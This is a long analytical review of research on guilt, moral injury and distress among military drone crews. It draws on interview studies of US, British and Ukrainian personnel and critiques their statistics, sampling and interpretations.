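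Two imagery analysts might both say that their lives lack purpose. One has spent months on night shifts watching an empty road for a mission nobody has explained, and no longer sees the point of the job. The other watched a family die after she had reported that the house was clear, and no longer believes that she or the people she works for are good. The first is bored and worn out, while the second may have a moral injury, but both would get low scores for existential well-being and might well feel exhausted.

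The same ambiguity affects "role conflict", which the distressed group also reported more often. The term covers incompatible demands at work, such as two supervisors who want different things from the same shift, or an order that a crew member thinks is wrong.

Time off might help researchers tell the two conditions apart. An analyst who lost her sense of purpose through overwork should regain some of it after a long leave or a move to regular hours. Rest may do little for someone troubled by what she did, and may give her more time to think about it. Researchers could also ask when the loss of meaning began and whether anything happened then.

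### How current the figures are

Most of the data come from a war that has ended. Otto and Webber's records end in 2011, Nelson and colleagues' in 2014 and Kieffer and Stahlman's in mid-2019. The surveys of stress behind the job-strain view date mainly from 2009 to 2014, when the Air Force was adding patrols faster than it could train crews. In 2015 the Air Force began a plan to improve crews' working conditions and morale. If hours and staffing have improved since those surveys, the share of distress that comes from job strain may have fallen.

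Earlier rates are also a poor guide to present ones because rates in the rest of the military have changed. In other Air Force jobs, newly recorded mental health and behavioural problems rose from 49 per thousand people a year in 2003 to 77 in 2019. In the latest figures for the whole active force, from *Diagnoses of Mental Health Disorders Among U.S. Active Component Service Members, 2021–2025* (2026), rates peaked in 2023 and then fell slightly. More than 582,000 service members received at least one mental health diagnosis between 2021 and 2025. A current rate for drone crews would mean little without rates for other personnel from the same years.

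Newer studies of drone crews mostly examine how their problems are connected rather than how common they are. *Pandemic concerns, occupational stressors, burnout, and psychological distress among U.S. Air Force* (2025) tests whether worries about Covid-19, stress at work and burnout lead to psychological distress. It extends the job-strain research into the 2020s, but working conditions during the pandemic were unusual. The study that Congress ordered should provide more recent rates.

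Data from outside the United States are limited. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, surveyed 41 Israeli drone operators, most of whom had seen battlefield scenes on screen. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the level that suggests a disorder, but an average can hide a few people with serious symptoms. With so small a sample, the true rate of illness among operators like them could have been as high as 7 per cent even if none of the 41 had been ill. The researchers also worked for the Israeli military.

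No rates of PTSD, burnout or moral injury among Ukrainian drone crews appear to have been published yet. Xue and colleagues cite a figure of 21.5 per cent for complex PTSD among Ukrainian troops who had been in combat, whatever their job. Complex PTSD is a form of the disorder that also damages a person's self-image, relationships and control of emotion. Since FPV pilots are in danger themselves, a high rate among them would not by itself show the effect of killing through a screen.

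## Which experiences bring on guilt

Surveys and medical records count symptoms but mostly don't record what caused them, so they can't show whether distance protects crews from guilt or watching strikes on camera causes it. To learn that, researchers have to ask crew members about particular strikes and how they felt afterwards. Three American studies, all with Air Force support, have done something close to this, but all three measured something broader than guilt.

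### Interviews with 111 people who had killed

Campo thought earlier surveys had obscured the effect of killing by mixing people who had killed with people who had not. Some included intelligence staff, and many pilots had not killed anyone either. In three of the squadrons he visited, 50, 42 and 64 per cent of pilots had used weapons in combat, and some pilots who fire miss or hit only empty buildings and vehicles. He therefore interviewed only pilots and sensor operators who had fired or guided a weapon in combat, 113 people in 13 squadrons, and left out two who were certain they had killed no one.

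The remaining 111 were 60 pilots and 51 sensor operators, about 4 per cent of all Predator and Reaper aircrew at the time. Interviews took 50 minutes on average. Campo asked each person what they felt straight after their first kill, a week or two later and a month or two later, and took notes by hand because the squadrons restricted electronic devices.

He counted a reaction only if it was stronger than everyday feelings. He called a negative reaction "disruptive" if it impaired the person's work or social life, and "unresolved" if the person was still seeking help or felt they had not returned to their earlier state of mind. People could report several reactions to the same strike.

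| Emotional reaction to first kill | All 111 | Pilots | Sensor operators | No earlier Air Force job | Had flown in crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 73.9% | 73.3% | 74.5% | 77.1% | 73.8% |
| Positive | 56.8% | 58.3% | 54.9% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Negative | 32.4% | 31.7% | 33.3% | 37.1% | 33.3% |
| Negative and disruptive | 6.3% | 3.3% | 9.8% | 20.0% | 0% |
| Negative and unresolved | 6.3% | 3.3% | 9.8% | 11.4% | 7.1% |

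Positive feelings were more common than negative ones, and 17 people had both. Typically, these 17 were glad that the mission had succeeded or that they had protected soldiers on the ground, and sorry they had taken a life. Most of the negative feelings passed within two days, but ten people had some that lasted longer.

Counting only disruptive emotions understates how many people's lives a first kill disturbed. When Campo asked about relationships, 15 people, or 13.5 per cent, described a disruptive change such as pulling away from family or friends, twice as many as reported disruptive emotions. One said, "My wife knows when I've struck because I'm pretty quiet for a while."

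His most striking figure, that 94 per cent had a psychological response to their first kill, means much less than it seems to because it includes changes in how people thought about their work, such as wanting to become a better aviator. 76 people reported a positive change of this kind. A pilot who felt nothing about the person they killed but became more motivated at work would be counted in the 94 per cent.

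The 32.4 per cent figure is also not a rate of guilt, because the negative emotions included anger, shock and frustration as well as sadness, and some had nothing to do with regret for the dead. One crew member felt "like a complete failure because we didn't kill all those enemy", until the controller on the ground phoned to say that the strike had helped his unit escape. The unresolved reactions are a closer measure of moral injury, which has to last, but even those may include distress with no moral content.

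The study also relied on volunteers from the squadrons, mostly whoever could get away from work for an hour, and could not reach most of the people whom the Air Force had already taken off flying duty for psychological trauma. A base psychologist estimated that Air Combat Command, the largest of the three commands in the study, had fewer than ten such cases in four years.

### Differences by role and background

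All seven people with disruptive emotions had joined drone crews as their first Air Force job. This group was younger than the rest, with an average age of about 26. None of the 42 people who had flown in crewed aircraft reported a disruptive emotion, nor did any of the 61 who had previously deployed to a combat zone. Campo lists these as two statistically significant differences, but both rest on the same seven people. Earlier flying or deployment may have prepared people for killing. Or those who could not cope with war may have left the service before they could move to drones, leaving the hardier ones.

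Sensor operators reported disruptive and unresolved emotions at three times the rate of pilots, but with only five sensor operators and two pilots in each category, the difference could easily be chance. Sensor operators were also more likely to react to a first kill by wanting a different job or feeling an aversion to killing (six sensor operators and one pilot), a difference that was barely statistically significant.

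Campo compared three pairs of groups on seven outcomes in each of three areas (emotions, relationships and thoughts about the job), which makes 63 comparisons. Three were statistically significant at the usual threshold, about as many as chance would produce if background made no difference. The difference between newcomers and the rest is too large for chance to be a likely explanation, but the difference between pilots and sensor operators needs to be tested in a bigger sample.

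Still, the figures for sensor operators fit poorly with the idea that responsibility passes up the chain of command. The pilot commands the crew and has the final say over whether to release a weapon. British doctors in the Second World War thought that this kind of responsibility explained why pilots broke down more often than other airmen. Campo expected the same pattern in drone crews and found the reverse. Sensor operators have less authority, but because they guide the missile, they may feel as strongly as the pilot that they did the killing.

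Pilots' earlier flying also seemed to matter. One of the ten who had flown fighters or bombers reported negative emotions after a first drone kill, compared with 12 of the 27 who had flown transport or reconnaissance aircraft. With so few fighter and bomber pilots, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Practice may dull the reaction, training may prepare people for it, or people who mind killing may avoid fighters. Campo also found that crew members who felt unprepared, or whose squadrons did not socialise after missions, were more likely to have negative reactions.

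### The video-game comparison

All 111 of Campo's interviewees rejected the comparison of their work to a video game, and about 85 per cent thought it was not even worth discussing. The strategist Christopher Coker had written that drone pilots came from a generation that spent more than 80 hours a week on online games. The interviewees averaged 2.4 hours a week, and the most any of them reported was 30.

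Campo's question invited crew members to deny that their work was like a video game, so their unanimity is less telling than it sounds. Campo asked on the interview sheet how they prevented the work from becoming a video game, then added "Stupid Question, Y / N?" Some of them qualified their denials. One said that gathering intelligence was like a video game until the crew prepared to strike, when a mental switch happened instantly. Another recalled that the work felt like a game at first and became real only after a deployment.

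Fourteen people, about one in six of those who answered, said they sometimes or often felt mentally disconnected from combat. Thirteen of them still reported some reaction to their first kill. Campo suggests that many felt cut off from the planning of the mission and the soldiers they were supporting, rather than from the killing. At least one crew member described something closer to what the critics feared, saying, "I want to be disconnected. It helps me prevent the remorse." Even so, distance doesn't seem to have removed this person's remorse automatically.

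### Harm to the wrong people

Early in the interviews, Campo noticed that some people were untroubled by their first kill but shaken by a later strike. So he compared ordinary first kills with strikes in which something had gone wrong or friendly troops were at risk.

| Strike | Any emotional reaction | Negative | Negative and disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kill without any of the events below | 71.6% | 27.9% | 5.5% |
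| Friendly troops in danger | 89.5% | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| Collateral damage, or nearly | 77.8% | 66.7% | 22.2% |
| Unintended casualties, or nearly | 81.8% | 72.7% | 27.3% |

The differences in negative reactions are statistically significant, and the other differences are not. Campo withheld the number of strikes in each group for security reasons but says the groups were small. The percentages may also be somewhat high, because the interview sheet asked people about their latest strike or one that stuck in their minds, and upsetting strikes are more likely to do so.

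The word "nearly" in the table matters because crew members reacted to harm they had almost done as well as to harm they did. "I was almost in tears when it hit me what we almost did," one said of a strike that could have killed the wrong people. The camera showed no innocent victim that day, so the images alone cannot explain the reaction.

Air Force psychologists later looked for the same kind of pattern in interviews with 74 Predator and Reaper crew members, which they published in 2018. They tested whether negative reactions went with:

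- a person's career, including years on drones, earlier deployments and number of strike missions
- personal circumstances, such as age, gender, marriage and dependants at home
- the mission, including how well the crew knew the target, how the strike turned out and whether the video was in high definition.

Only two experiences raised the risk. The relative risk was 1.91 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26) for people who had witnessed civilian casualties and 1.94 (1.14 to 3.29) for those who had witnessed damage to property.

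A relative risk is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. The following figures are invented to show how it works. Suppose that 20 of the 74 crew members had seen civilians die and 54 had not:

| | Negative reaction | No negative reaction | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw civilians die | 12 | 8 | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
| Did not | 17 | 37 | 17 ÷ 54 = 31.5% |

The relative risk is 60 ÷ 31.5, or about 1.9, so people who saw civilians die were nearly twice as likely to react badly. A relative risk of 1 would mean that seeing civilians die made no difference. The actual confidence intervals are wide, and their lower ends are only just above 1, so seeing civilians die might raise the risk by a tenth or might more than triple it.

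Campo used a different measure, the odds ratio, which compares the number of people who reacted for each person who did not. In the invented example the odds are 12 to 8 in one group and 17 to 37 in the other, and dividing them gives about 3.3, although the risk has not even doubled. When a reaction is common, an odds ratio is always further from 1 than the relative risk. Campo reports odds ratios of 3.0 for troops in danger, 4.1 for collateral damage and 7.2 for unintended casualties, and describes the last as "7.2 times more likely". That can't be right, since 7.2 times 27.9 per cent is more than 200 per cent. His own percentages give relative risks of about 1.9, 2.4 and 2.6. (They also give an odds ratio of about 5.2 for collateral damage, not 4.1.)

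When converted to the same scale, the results of the two sets of interviews are fairly similar, with harm to the wrong people or things roughly doubling the risk of a negative reaction. The two sets are not independent, however, because the Air Force research wing that includes the psychologists' school supported Campo's project, both teams looked at many of the same factors, and some crew members may have taken part in both.

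Closeness to the victim does not easily explain the result for property, since damage to a building does not in itself involve a victim. But a crew that sees a damaged building learns that the strike went beyond its target and that somebody might have been inside. The crew may also face an investigation, and some of the negative reactions may have been worry about that. One missile can hit both a house and the people in it, so the risks linked to damaging property and to harming people may largely come from the same strikes.

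### Danger to friendly troops

In Campo's thesis, strikes to protect troops in danger produced the highest rate of emotional reactions, nearly 90 per cent. These crews had never met the soldiers they were watching over, but one pilot broke down during the interview while describing a mission two years earlier in which friendly soldiers had died as his aircraft circled overhead. A sensor operator had been unable to drive after supporting troops under fire.

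Campo found more negative emotion after strikes in defence of friendly troops than after ordinary first kills. This complicates Enemark's proposal to allow drone strikes only for this purpose, which Enemark expected to be easier on the conscience than targeted killing. But Campo did not compare these strikes with targeted killings. The distress often came from a sense of having failed the troops, even when the strike succeeded, so someone may feel very guilty about a soldier he didn't save and not at all guilty about the enemy he killed.

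Restricting strikes to the defence of troops might therefore replace one source of guilt with another. It would also give crews more of the missions that satisfied them most when they went well. Four people told Campo they had felt euphoria for more than a day, and all four attributed it to completing the mission or removing a threat to friendly troops.

### Long watching and sharp video

Campo asked people who had tracked a target for more than a day whether they had developed deep personal knowledge of the target or an "intimate connection" to it. All said no, and none recalled a particular reaction to killing such a target. The 2018 interviews also showed no higher risk among people who knew their target well.

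High-definition video made no appreciable difference in either study. Campo's interviewees noticed more gore but said it did not affect them. One was "already desensitized by seeing pictures" that soldiers had sent back from earlier missions. Such desensitization is closer to what critics of drones feared than to a healthy conscience.

The question about a connection was blunt. An airman may hear it as asking whether he was fond of the enemy, and say no even though the target's children still bother him. Another interviewee, arguing that the work was nothing like a game, said, "I see basic patterns of life. Their kids look like my kids." This is the recognition of shared humanity that Blair and House, Lee and Enemark all describe, rather than affection for a target.

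Campo also withheld how many people had tracked a target and for how long, so readers can't tell how many cases the result is based on. The 2018 sample could easily have missed a real effect. If 25 of the 74 had known their target well, and 10 of those 25 had reacted badly compared with 14 of the other 49, the relative risk would be 1.4. Its confidence interval would run from about 0.7 to 2.7, so the researchers would have reported no significant link.

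The video comparison is an even weaker test of whether seeing the victim matters. The older cameras already gave a clear picture, with 480 lines of detail, and the new ones raised this to 720. To find out, researchers would need to compare drone crews with people who kill without seeing their victims, such as artillery crews.

One of Campo's detailed cases suggests that guilt can arise without long observation of the target. A sensor operator under 21, who wanted to know "if God was OK with what I was doing", had tracked the man he killed for only a few minutes. After professional help he went back to flying, killed again and reported no significant reaction.

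Another case from the thesis suggests that being responsible for a death may matter more than seeing it. A pilot who had killed in three engagements complained that young intelligence staff in his squadron had been too happy about the strikes. He said they did not understand how serious killing was because they were "simply watching it on the screen" while he was responsible for the death. But several squadrons had asked Campo to interview their intelligence staff because they had already seen signs of distress in at least one of them. Campo declined because he was studying people who had killed, so the thesis can't show whether watching without firing makes people callous, harms them or does both.

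### The Air Force's 2026 model

The Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine has tried to identify which on-screen events are associated with moral injury across a wider range of drone personnel. In slides presented in August 2026, Colon Rivera and colleagues examined how often about 370 people reported seeing each of 16 kinds of event, how much support they felt they had, and how these answers related to each other and to scores on the Moral Injury Events Scale. They scored support from colleagues and from leaders separately. For moral injury, they used an overall total and separate scores for wrongs witnessed, one's own wrongs and betrayal.

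The study included 128 analyses, one for each combination of 16 events, two kinds of support and four outcomes. Each analysis tested whether the event made a difference to moral injury scores, whether support did, and whether support changed the effect of the event.

They measured the size of each effect with partial eta-squared, which is the variation one factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. If seeing dead civilians explained 6 units of variation and 94 remained unexplained, partial eta-squared would be 0.06. They counted 0.05 as moderate and 0.10 as strong.

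They also calculated the share of tests that were statistically significant, which they called the hit rate. At the usual threshold, 5 per cent of tests would be significant by chance if there were no real effects. Three of the 16 events concerned friendly forces, so they appeared in 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 tests, of which about one would be significant by chance. If 12 of the 24 were significant, the hit rate would be 50 per cent, ten times the rate expected by chance.

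The comparison with 5 per cent is fair on average but can mislead in any one survey. The 24 tests use the same people, each event appears twice against every outcome, and the overall score includes the other three scores, so one coincidence can produce several hits. A hit rate of 50 per cent would still be hard to explain by chance, but a rate of 10 or 15 per cent is much less convincing.

The events on screen mattered about twice as much as support did. Events that involved non-combatants or a sense of responsibility mattered most, which fits the two sets of interviews. But these events were most closely linked to scores for witnessing wrongs, which are weak evidence of whether people blame themselves. If feeling responsible for a death causes guilt, it should be most closely linked to the statements about breaking one's own moral code.

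Support from leaders mainly affected scores for betrayal. Colon Rivera and colleagues suggest training leaders to give better support and build trust. This is sensible advice, but the finding is weak evidence for it, because a person who feels betrayed by leaders will probably also rate them as unsupportive. The two questionnaires may have measured the same complaint.

The evidence that support cushions people against what they see was weaker. These effects appeared only two to three times as often as chance would predict. Support sometimes softened the effect of an event, as expected, and sometimes did not. The team thinks that people with close ties to their unit may feel more pressure not to let anyone down.

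The slides give averages over groups of tests, which hide how much any single kind of event matters. The survey also took place only once, so it can't separate cause from effect.

### What survives of each view

Nearly a third of Campo's interviewees felt bad after a first kill, and more than 70 per cent felt bad after a strike that killed or nearly killed the wrong people. These findings contradict the strongest form of the distance view, which holds that a screen turns killing into a game. If the screen had fully shielded the interviewees, their feelings would not have depended so much on what they saw on it.

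A weaker form of the distance view is still possible. Two-thirds of the interviewees had no negative emotion after a first kill, and few had one that lasted. Nobody has put the same questions to other combatants, so it is unknown whether soldiers at close range would feel more. Campo found that the available studies of Second World War airmen and of Vietnam and Iraq veterans measured different things, such as breakdown or PTSD. He accepts that distance "may be reducing the potency" of crews' reactions. The distance view also predicted the lack of any effect from long tracking or sharper video.

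Drone crews can be deeply upset by killing, as the intimacy view holds, but the two studies that tested its prediction that guilt grows with time spent watching found no support for it. Blair and House suggest that learning what a target has done can cancel out the bond formed by watching. This may be the explanation, because neither study recorded what crews believed about their targets.

The evidence best supports a third account, in which guilt depends mainly on what the strike did and whether the crew members feel responsible for it. This would explain why near misses distress crews, why damaged property seems to matter and why some crews grieve for troops they failed to protect. It would also explain why a sensor operator could break down over a man he had watched for a few minutes. But all three studies rely on people's own reports of what happened and how they felt, and none measured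 responsibility separately from the reaction to it.

### Separating familiarity from responsibility

Crews who track a target for weeks often don't fire the missile themselves, because the strike may come on someone else's shift. Researchers could use this to compare four groups:

| Group | If familiarity causes the guilt | If responsibility causes the guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked the target for weeks, then fired | High | High |
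| Tracked the target for weeks, then watched another crew fire | High | Low |
| Took over shortly before the strike and fired | Low | High |
| Joined shortly before the strike and only watched | Low | Low |

If people who knew the target but did not fire felt more guilt than people who fired at a stranger, familiarity would be a stronger cause of guilt than firing. If both causes mattered, people who had tracked the target and then fired should feel the most guilt.

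Shift rotas are close to random, but the researchers would have to check whether commanders picked their most experienced crews for difficult strikes. They should take roles and tracking times from flight records, not from memory. They should also record before the strike what each person believed about the target, which would test Blair and House's theory as well. They should ask about guilt specifically, within a month of the strike and again a year later. They would also have to choose the watchers carefully, because an analyst who reported that a house was clear may feel as responsible as the person who fired.

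Such a study would need to be much larger than the existing ones. If 30 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other felt guilty, researchers would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Only the Air Force could find that many people and match them to its flight records. It would also have to release tracking times, at least in broad categories, which Campo could not do.

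## How crews reconcile killing with their own ethics

If guilt depends mainly on what a strike did and who feels responsible for it, crew members can live with a death more easily when they believe the strike was right or that someone else made the decision. They look for support for these beliefs in the danger to troops on the ground, the law, the justice of the war, duty and religion, though a few refuse to fire.

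### The reasons crews give

Many of the pilots and sensor operators Campo interviewed told him that their strikes protected people. "I'm capable of killing because it's saving lives," one said. A sensor operator who had felt bad about his first strike was joyful after his second, which helped troops under fire. Several crew members took more satisfaction from supporting troops than from firing. But crews get no comfort from this justification when the troops they are supporting die.

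Crews also rely on the judgement of intelligence staff and the controller on the ground, because they can see what a man does but often can't tell who he is. One crew member said that killing was no great matter "as long as the right guy gets hit", but this reasoning is little help to a crew that has killed the wrong man.

Legal approval doesn't settle the matter for everyone. For *Killing, living with killing and moral injury* (2024), Lambert, a lieutenant colonel who had served on combat aviation operations in Afghanistan, interviewed 15 British veterans of the war there, 12 of them attack-helicopter crew, and collected questionnaires from 30 aircrew. The helicopter crews did not work remotely, but they faced a similar problem when they attacked people who were not threatening anyone at that moment. They understood the rules of war and found killing in self-defence fairly easy to justify.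 They struggled more with planned attacks on listed insurgents, who were often unarmed and driving along like anyone else. One pilot said that nothing had prepared him for "the ritual of hunting" them. This supports Enemark's expectation that targeted killing is harder on the conscience than the defence of troops. It also suggests that the crew's own safety is not the main reason targeted killing is harder, because the helicopter crews were in danger themselves.

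Crews who believe in a just cause have a reason why a particular person should die. Campo's interviewees called their targets terrorists or "bad dudes". One interviewee was glad to have killed a man who was trying to kill friendly troops, but then thought about the man's family and wondered whether someone had forced him to fight.

Crews can also lose faith in a cause years later. Of the 30 aircrew who answered Lambert's questionnaire, 27 felt betrayed by people outside the Army's chain of command. Many of those he interviewed felt ashamed that Britain had failed Afghans who had risked their lives to help it, and they no longer believed in what their strikes had been for. One pilot feared that everything he had worked for "had no meaning at all". Lambert drew his respondents from a community he knew, and people who felt let down may have been more likely to answer, so the share of all helicopter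 crews who felt betrayed may be lower.

Others place responsibility for the killing on the country they serve. "I am the last cog in a wheel of U.S. national policy," one of Campo's interviewees said, adding that the work brought neither pain nor pride. Another still wondered "What did I do?" and coped by remembering that the job required it. Both remarks resemble what Bandura calls displaced responsibility, though the second interviewee's conscience still troubled them.

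Crew members can accept these reasons and still feel regret. Seventeen of the 111 interviewees (about 15 per cent) felt both good and bad about their first kill, just over a fifth of those who had any emotional reaction to it. One was proud and excited for a couple of days. This person did not feel guilty, but would not choose to strike again.

### Refusing to fire

Eight of Campo's interviewees said they were uncomfortable with killing. Four, about 4 per cent of the whole group, had got out of a mission to avoid killing. Two told their superiors, and the other two secretly changed the flying schedule. The remaining four said they would still fire, out of duty or because they did not want to let their squadron down.

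The true rate of refusal is probably higher. Campo interviewed only people who had killed at least once, so anyone who refused from the start is missing. He also began asking about refusal only after several crew members had raised it. A psychologist at Creech Air Force Base told him that the Air Force had taken at least ten Predator and Reaper crew members off flying duty in four years because of an aversion to killing. Grossman found no refusals at the longest range he studied, and Reaper crews are much farther from their targets.

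Crew members have reasons to hide their reluctance to strike. "Striking is street cred, whether you admit publicly or not," one said, and a person who asks to be excused loses that standing. Swapping shifts in secret avoids the embarrassment. It keeps the crew member from killing, but a colleague has to fire instead, and the target may die anyway.

Refusing a particular strike is more common than refusing to kill at all. Twenty-two people, more than a third of those Campo asked, had delayed or declined to fire because something "did not feel right". All of them believed they had prevented harm to the wrong people or things, but nobody verified this, and some may have spared a legitimate target. Still, these crews took some responsibility themselves instead of leaving it all to the chain of command, and their unease may have saved lives.

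### Preparation and company

Three-quarters of Campo's interviewees felt psychologically prepared for their first kill. They credited older colleagues' war stories, seeing others strike, or missions on which they had almost fired. Others said that nobody can know until they have done it. Campo concluded that people who felt unprepared fared worse, but he based this on differences between groups:

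| Group | Felt prepared | Negative emotions after first kill | Emotions that disrupted work or social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former fighter and bomber pilots | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Former transport and reconnaissance pilots | 65% | 44% | 0% |
| No earlier Air Force job | 68% | 37% | 20% |
| All pilots | 71% | 32% | 3% |
| All sensor operators | 80% | 33% | 10% |

The former fighter and bomber pilots fit Campo's conclusion, although there were only ten of them. Sensor operators do not fit it, because they felt better prepared than pilots yet had negative emotions about as often and disruptive ones more often. Campo also asked about preparedness after the event, and someone who had reacted badly might well decide in hindsight that they had not been ready.

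Training programs differ widely in how openly they discuss killing. At Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, the colonel in charge of training Predator and Reaper crews told them that they were going to kill and gave them a chance to leave. One of Lambert's helicopter pilots recalled, "No one ever told me I was going to kill". Lambert found that the helicopter crews received no formal ethics training and felt ready for killing in every way except morally. Their official vocabulary replaced "killing" with terms such as "engagements" and "target effect". Ten years after his last deployment, one pilot admitted, "I still find it hard to say killing". Lambert wants the armed forces to use the word openly from the start of training.

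Woolley reached a similar conclusion about the RAF from published research. The service has no formal programme for discussing killing at any stage of training. Woolley recommends that such discussions start early, continue throughout a career and take place regularly in Reaper squadrons, whether or not a strike is likely. Woolley concedes that nobody has yet shown that early discussion protects people.

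Socialising after a mission may also help. Only 24 per cent of Campo's interviewees said their squadron commonly socialised after a strike. Of these, 15 per cent reacted negatively to their first kill, compared with 36 per cent of the others. Campo describes people in squadrons that did not socialise as over three times as likely to react badly, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their risk was about 2.4 times as high.

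The evidence for this is fragile. Fifteen per cent of such a small group is about four people. Campo looked for the link after noticing that three people with disruptive reactions came from squadrons that did not socialise, then tested it on interviews that included those three. All six people with disruptive reactions whose answers he had came from such squadrons, which he found striking. But about three-quarters of all his interviewees did too, so this would happen by chance about one time in five. Squadrons also tended to skip socialising because they were understaffed and overworked, which could itself make people feel worse.

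The content of a debrief may matter as much as whether crews hold one. Lambert's helicopter crews met after each attack to review the aircraft's video. They discussed the weapon, the rules and the result, but rarely the people who had died. An intelligence officer called the sessions "almost clinical", and one pilot dreaded them because they left him feeling cut off from the rest of the team.

According to Woolley, the RAF asks its Reaper crews after every mission whether they have seen anything that calls for Trauma Risk Management, in which trained colleagues help people talk through an upsetting event. The RAF now requires it after every strike on a person, because people who kill repeatedly may stop noticing that they need help. Personnel like the method, but there is little evidence that it prevents lasting distress. In 2017 RAF medical officers found no more mental illness among Reaper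 crews than in the rest of the armed forces. But crews and their families reported more drinking, tiredness and emotional instability around the time of a strike, and the RAF gave the Reaper force a specialist in psychological wellbeing.

Other people's opinions can also affect whether crew members think their work is legitimate. Woolley notes that protesters often gather outside RAF Waddington, where some Reaper crews work, and that for years crew members received no campaign medals and wore wings of a different colour from other pilots'. The RAF began awarding them medals in 2019 and now gives new drone pilots the same wings as other pilots. These changes may help crews feel that they belong, but crews can't use them to judge whether a particular strike was right.

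### Ukraine's drone pilots

Crews find it easier to believe their cause is just when they are fighting an invader. For Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026), a reporter interviewed nine Ukrainian pilots at a military drone competition in May, asking how they felt about the Russian soldiers they had maimed or killed and how they slept. All nine said they slept fine. Several argued that any Russian soldier who sets foot in Ukraine makes himself a legitimate target. Shturman, whose family had fled their home town when the Russians took it, said he hadn't felt much sympathy when a drone hit a Russian soldier. Kiper, who estimates that his drones have hit more than 500 soldiers, admitted to "some pleasure" in scoring hits.

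Artem, who has flown at least 1,000 missions, does not like killing, but he thinks each attack stops the enemy from hitting his comrades. He has no pity for the men he hits. "For me a hit is just a statistic," he said. Campo's interviewees might have given the same reason for fighting, but Artem's attitude to the dead is closer to what critics of remote killing feared.

No commanders or press officers were present, so the pilots could speak fairly freely. But they were among the best in the army, and someone who had broken down or refused to fly would not have been at the competition. A person can sleep well and still believe they have done something terrible. These answers also don't show how the pilots will feel after the war. Some of Lambert's helicopter crews enjoyed the chase during their tours in Afghanistan and felt guilty only once they were home. The Ukrainians may fare better, since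 they are defending their own country and have less reason to doubt the cause later.

For *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life*, Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia (2026) and their team at Veteran Hub, a Ukrainian organisation that supports veterans, held in-depth interviews with former drone operators between March and June 2026. They reject the early assumption that killing through a screen resembles a video game and therefore does less psychological harm. A 39-year-old veteran said, "You don't feel like it's a computer game", and described feeling as if he himself were flying over the houses and rivers into enemy territory.

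American and other researchers have linked drone operators' distress to long surveillance, the daily return home and secrecy about the work. In discussing guilt, Skorokhod and colleagues warn that these findings either do not apply to Ukraine or need checking there, because the crews studied were safe and were not fighting to free their own land. They are surely right about the daily return home, since Ukrainian crews at the front do not go home each day. Their point is less clear for surveillance, because a reconnaissance operator in Ukraine may also watch the same soldiers for a long time. A just cause may lessen the guilt of killing those soldiers, but the operator may still see them as people.

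### Faith and chaplains

Religious faith can lead people to condemn a killing as well as excuse it. The young sensor operator in Campo's study who wondered whether God approved of his work asked a chaplain about it. Tom Webber, a US Navy chaplain, heard much the same question from troops who expected to shoot people at close range. A psychologist can tell someone that such a reaction is normal, but that does not answer whether God permits the killing.

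Chaplains can talk to crews about a strike only if they are allowed to hear about it. The US Air Force has assigned its Reaper squadrons teams of psychologists, physiologists and chaplains who have the security clearances to discuss missions in full. Woolley wants the RAF's wellbeing advisers to have similar clearances.

Australia's armed forces have done the most to give chaplains a method for addressing moral injury. In Pastoral Narrative Disclosure, a person tells a chaplain what happened, much as in confession, and the chaplain helps them build a new account of it that restores their sense of worth and purpose. The programme also uses parts of adaptive disclosure, a therapy in which people learn about moral injury, relive the event, talk it through with a moral authority, and consider forgiveness and ways to make amends. Participants do not need to be religious.

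The armed forces have trained 250 chaplains in the method, and 95 per cent of them said they now understood moral injury better. Their opinion of the course is not evidence that crew members recovered. In a trial of adaptive disclosure with 44 American marines, participants found the therapy helpful and their symptoms improved. The trial had no comparison group, so some of them might have improved without the therapy, and it did not include drone crews.

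### Guilt as symptom or judgement

Campo and Woolley both think an air force should not try to get rid of all guilt. Campo would have been alarmed if no crew member had felt bad after a kill, and wants commanders to reduce only the reactions that disrupt people's lives or never resolve. Woolley expects some moral injury in any service drawn from a society that condemns killing, and warns that treating every such reaction as an illness may make the problem look bigger than it is. Both would judge guilt largely by the damage it does, but this is a poor guide to whether the guilt is justified, because justified guilt can ruin someone's life and people may get over unjustified guilt in two days.

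There is a good case for relieving guilt whatever its cause. Guilt that lasts for years can break up families, and it does nothing for the people the strike killed. It is also an unreliable sign of wrongdoing. Some crew members have felt guilty about soldiers they could not have saved, while others feel nothing after a strike they should have questioned. Crews kill on their country's orders, and it seems unfair that a sensor operator of 20 should bear the moral burden of decisions made by generals and ministers.

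But the 22 people who held their fire also acted on unease. If training or therapy taught crews to treat such feelings as symptoms to manage, it might weaken the one safeguard that depends on the crew. Someone who feels guilty after doing wrong also understands the situation better than someone who feels fine. Calling that guilt a symptom could sound like saying the death did not matter.

How to help someone with guilt depends largely on whether the belief behind it is true. Tom, the sensor operator whose missile hit a farmhouse with a toddler inside, might believe he should have known the child was there. If nobody could have known, the belief is false, and a clinician who is allowed to hear the details could help him see that. If an analyst had reported a child there that morning and the crew fired anyway, the belief would be partly true. Tom would still deserve help, but treatment should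 not persuade him that he had nothing to regret. He would need some way to acknowledge the death or make amends, which is hard when the family lives on another continent and the strike is secret.

Some cases have no agreed answer. If Tom knew that the strike might kill a civilian and accepted the risk because the target was important, his guilt depends partly on whether the war was worth such deaths. A clinician has no special authority on that question, and a military chaplain works for an institution with a stake in the answer. Mattson, Peteet and Maguen's warning against hurrying to correct a patient's moral judgement applies most strongly here.

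Woolley's recommendations face the same difficulty. Woolley suggests telling crews early on that responsibility for a strike lies with the chain of command and the service. This advice draws on interviews with British veterans who recovered, often after years, by blaming commanders or the Ministry of Defence. But Woolley also admires the German and Dutch forces, which encourage soldiers to test orders against their own conscience and challenge any they think immoral. It is hard to teach both, because a sensor operator who has learned to judge each strike cannot easily say afterwards that someone else was responsible for it.

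A veteran who concludes, once the facts are known, that a commander ignored a warning may be right, but a crew that learns in advance to blame the commander has an excuse for every strike, including the ones it should have stopped. Woolley assumes that the RAF's strikes are lawful and ethical, and so expects crews' challenges to improve the conversation afterwards without changing what happens to the target. The American crews who held their fire, however, believed that their challenges had changed what happened to the target.

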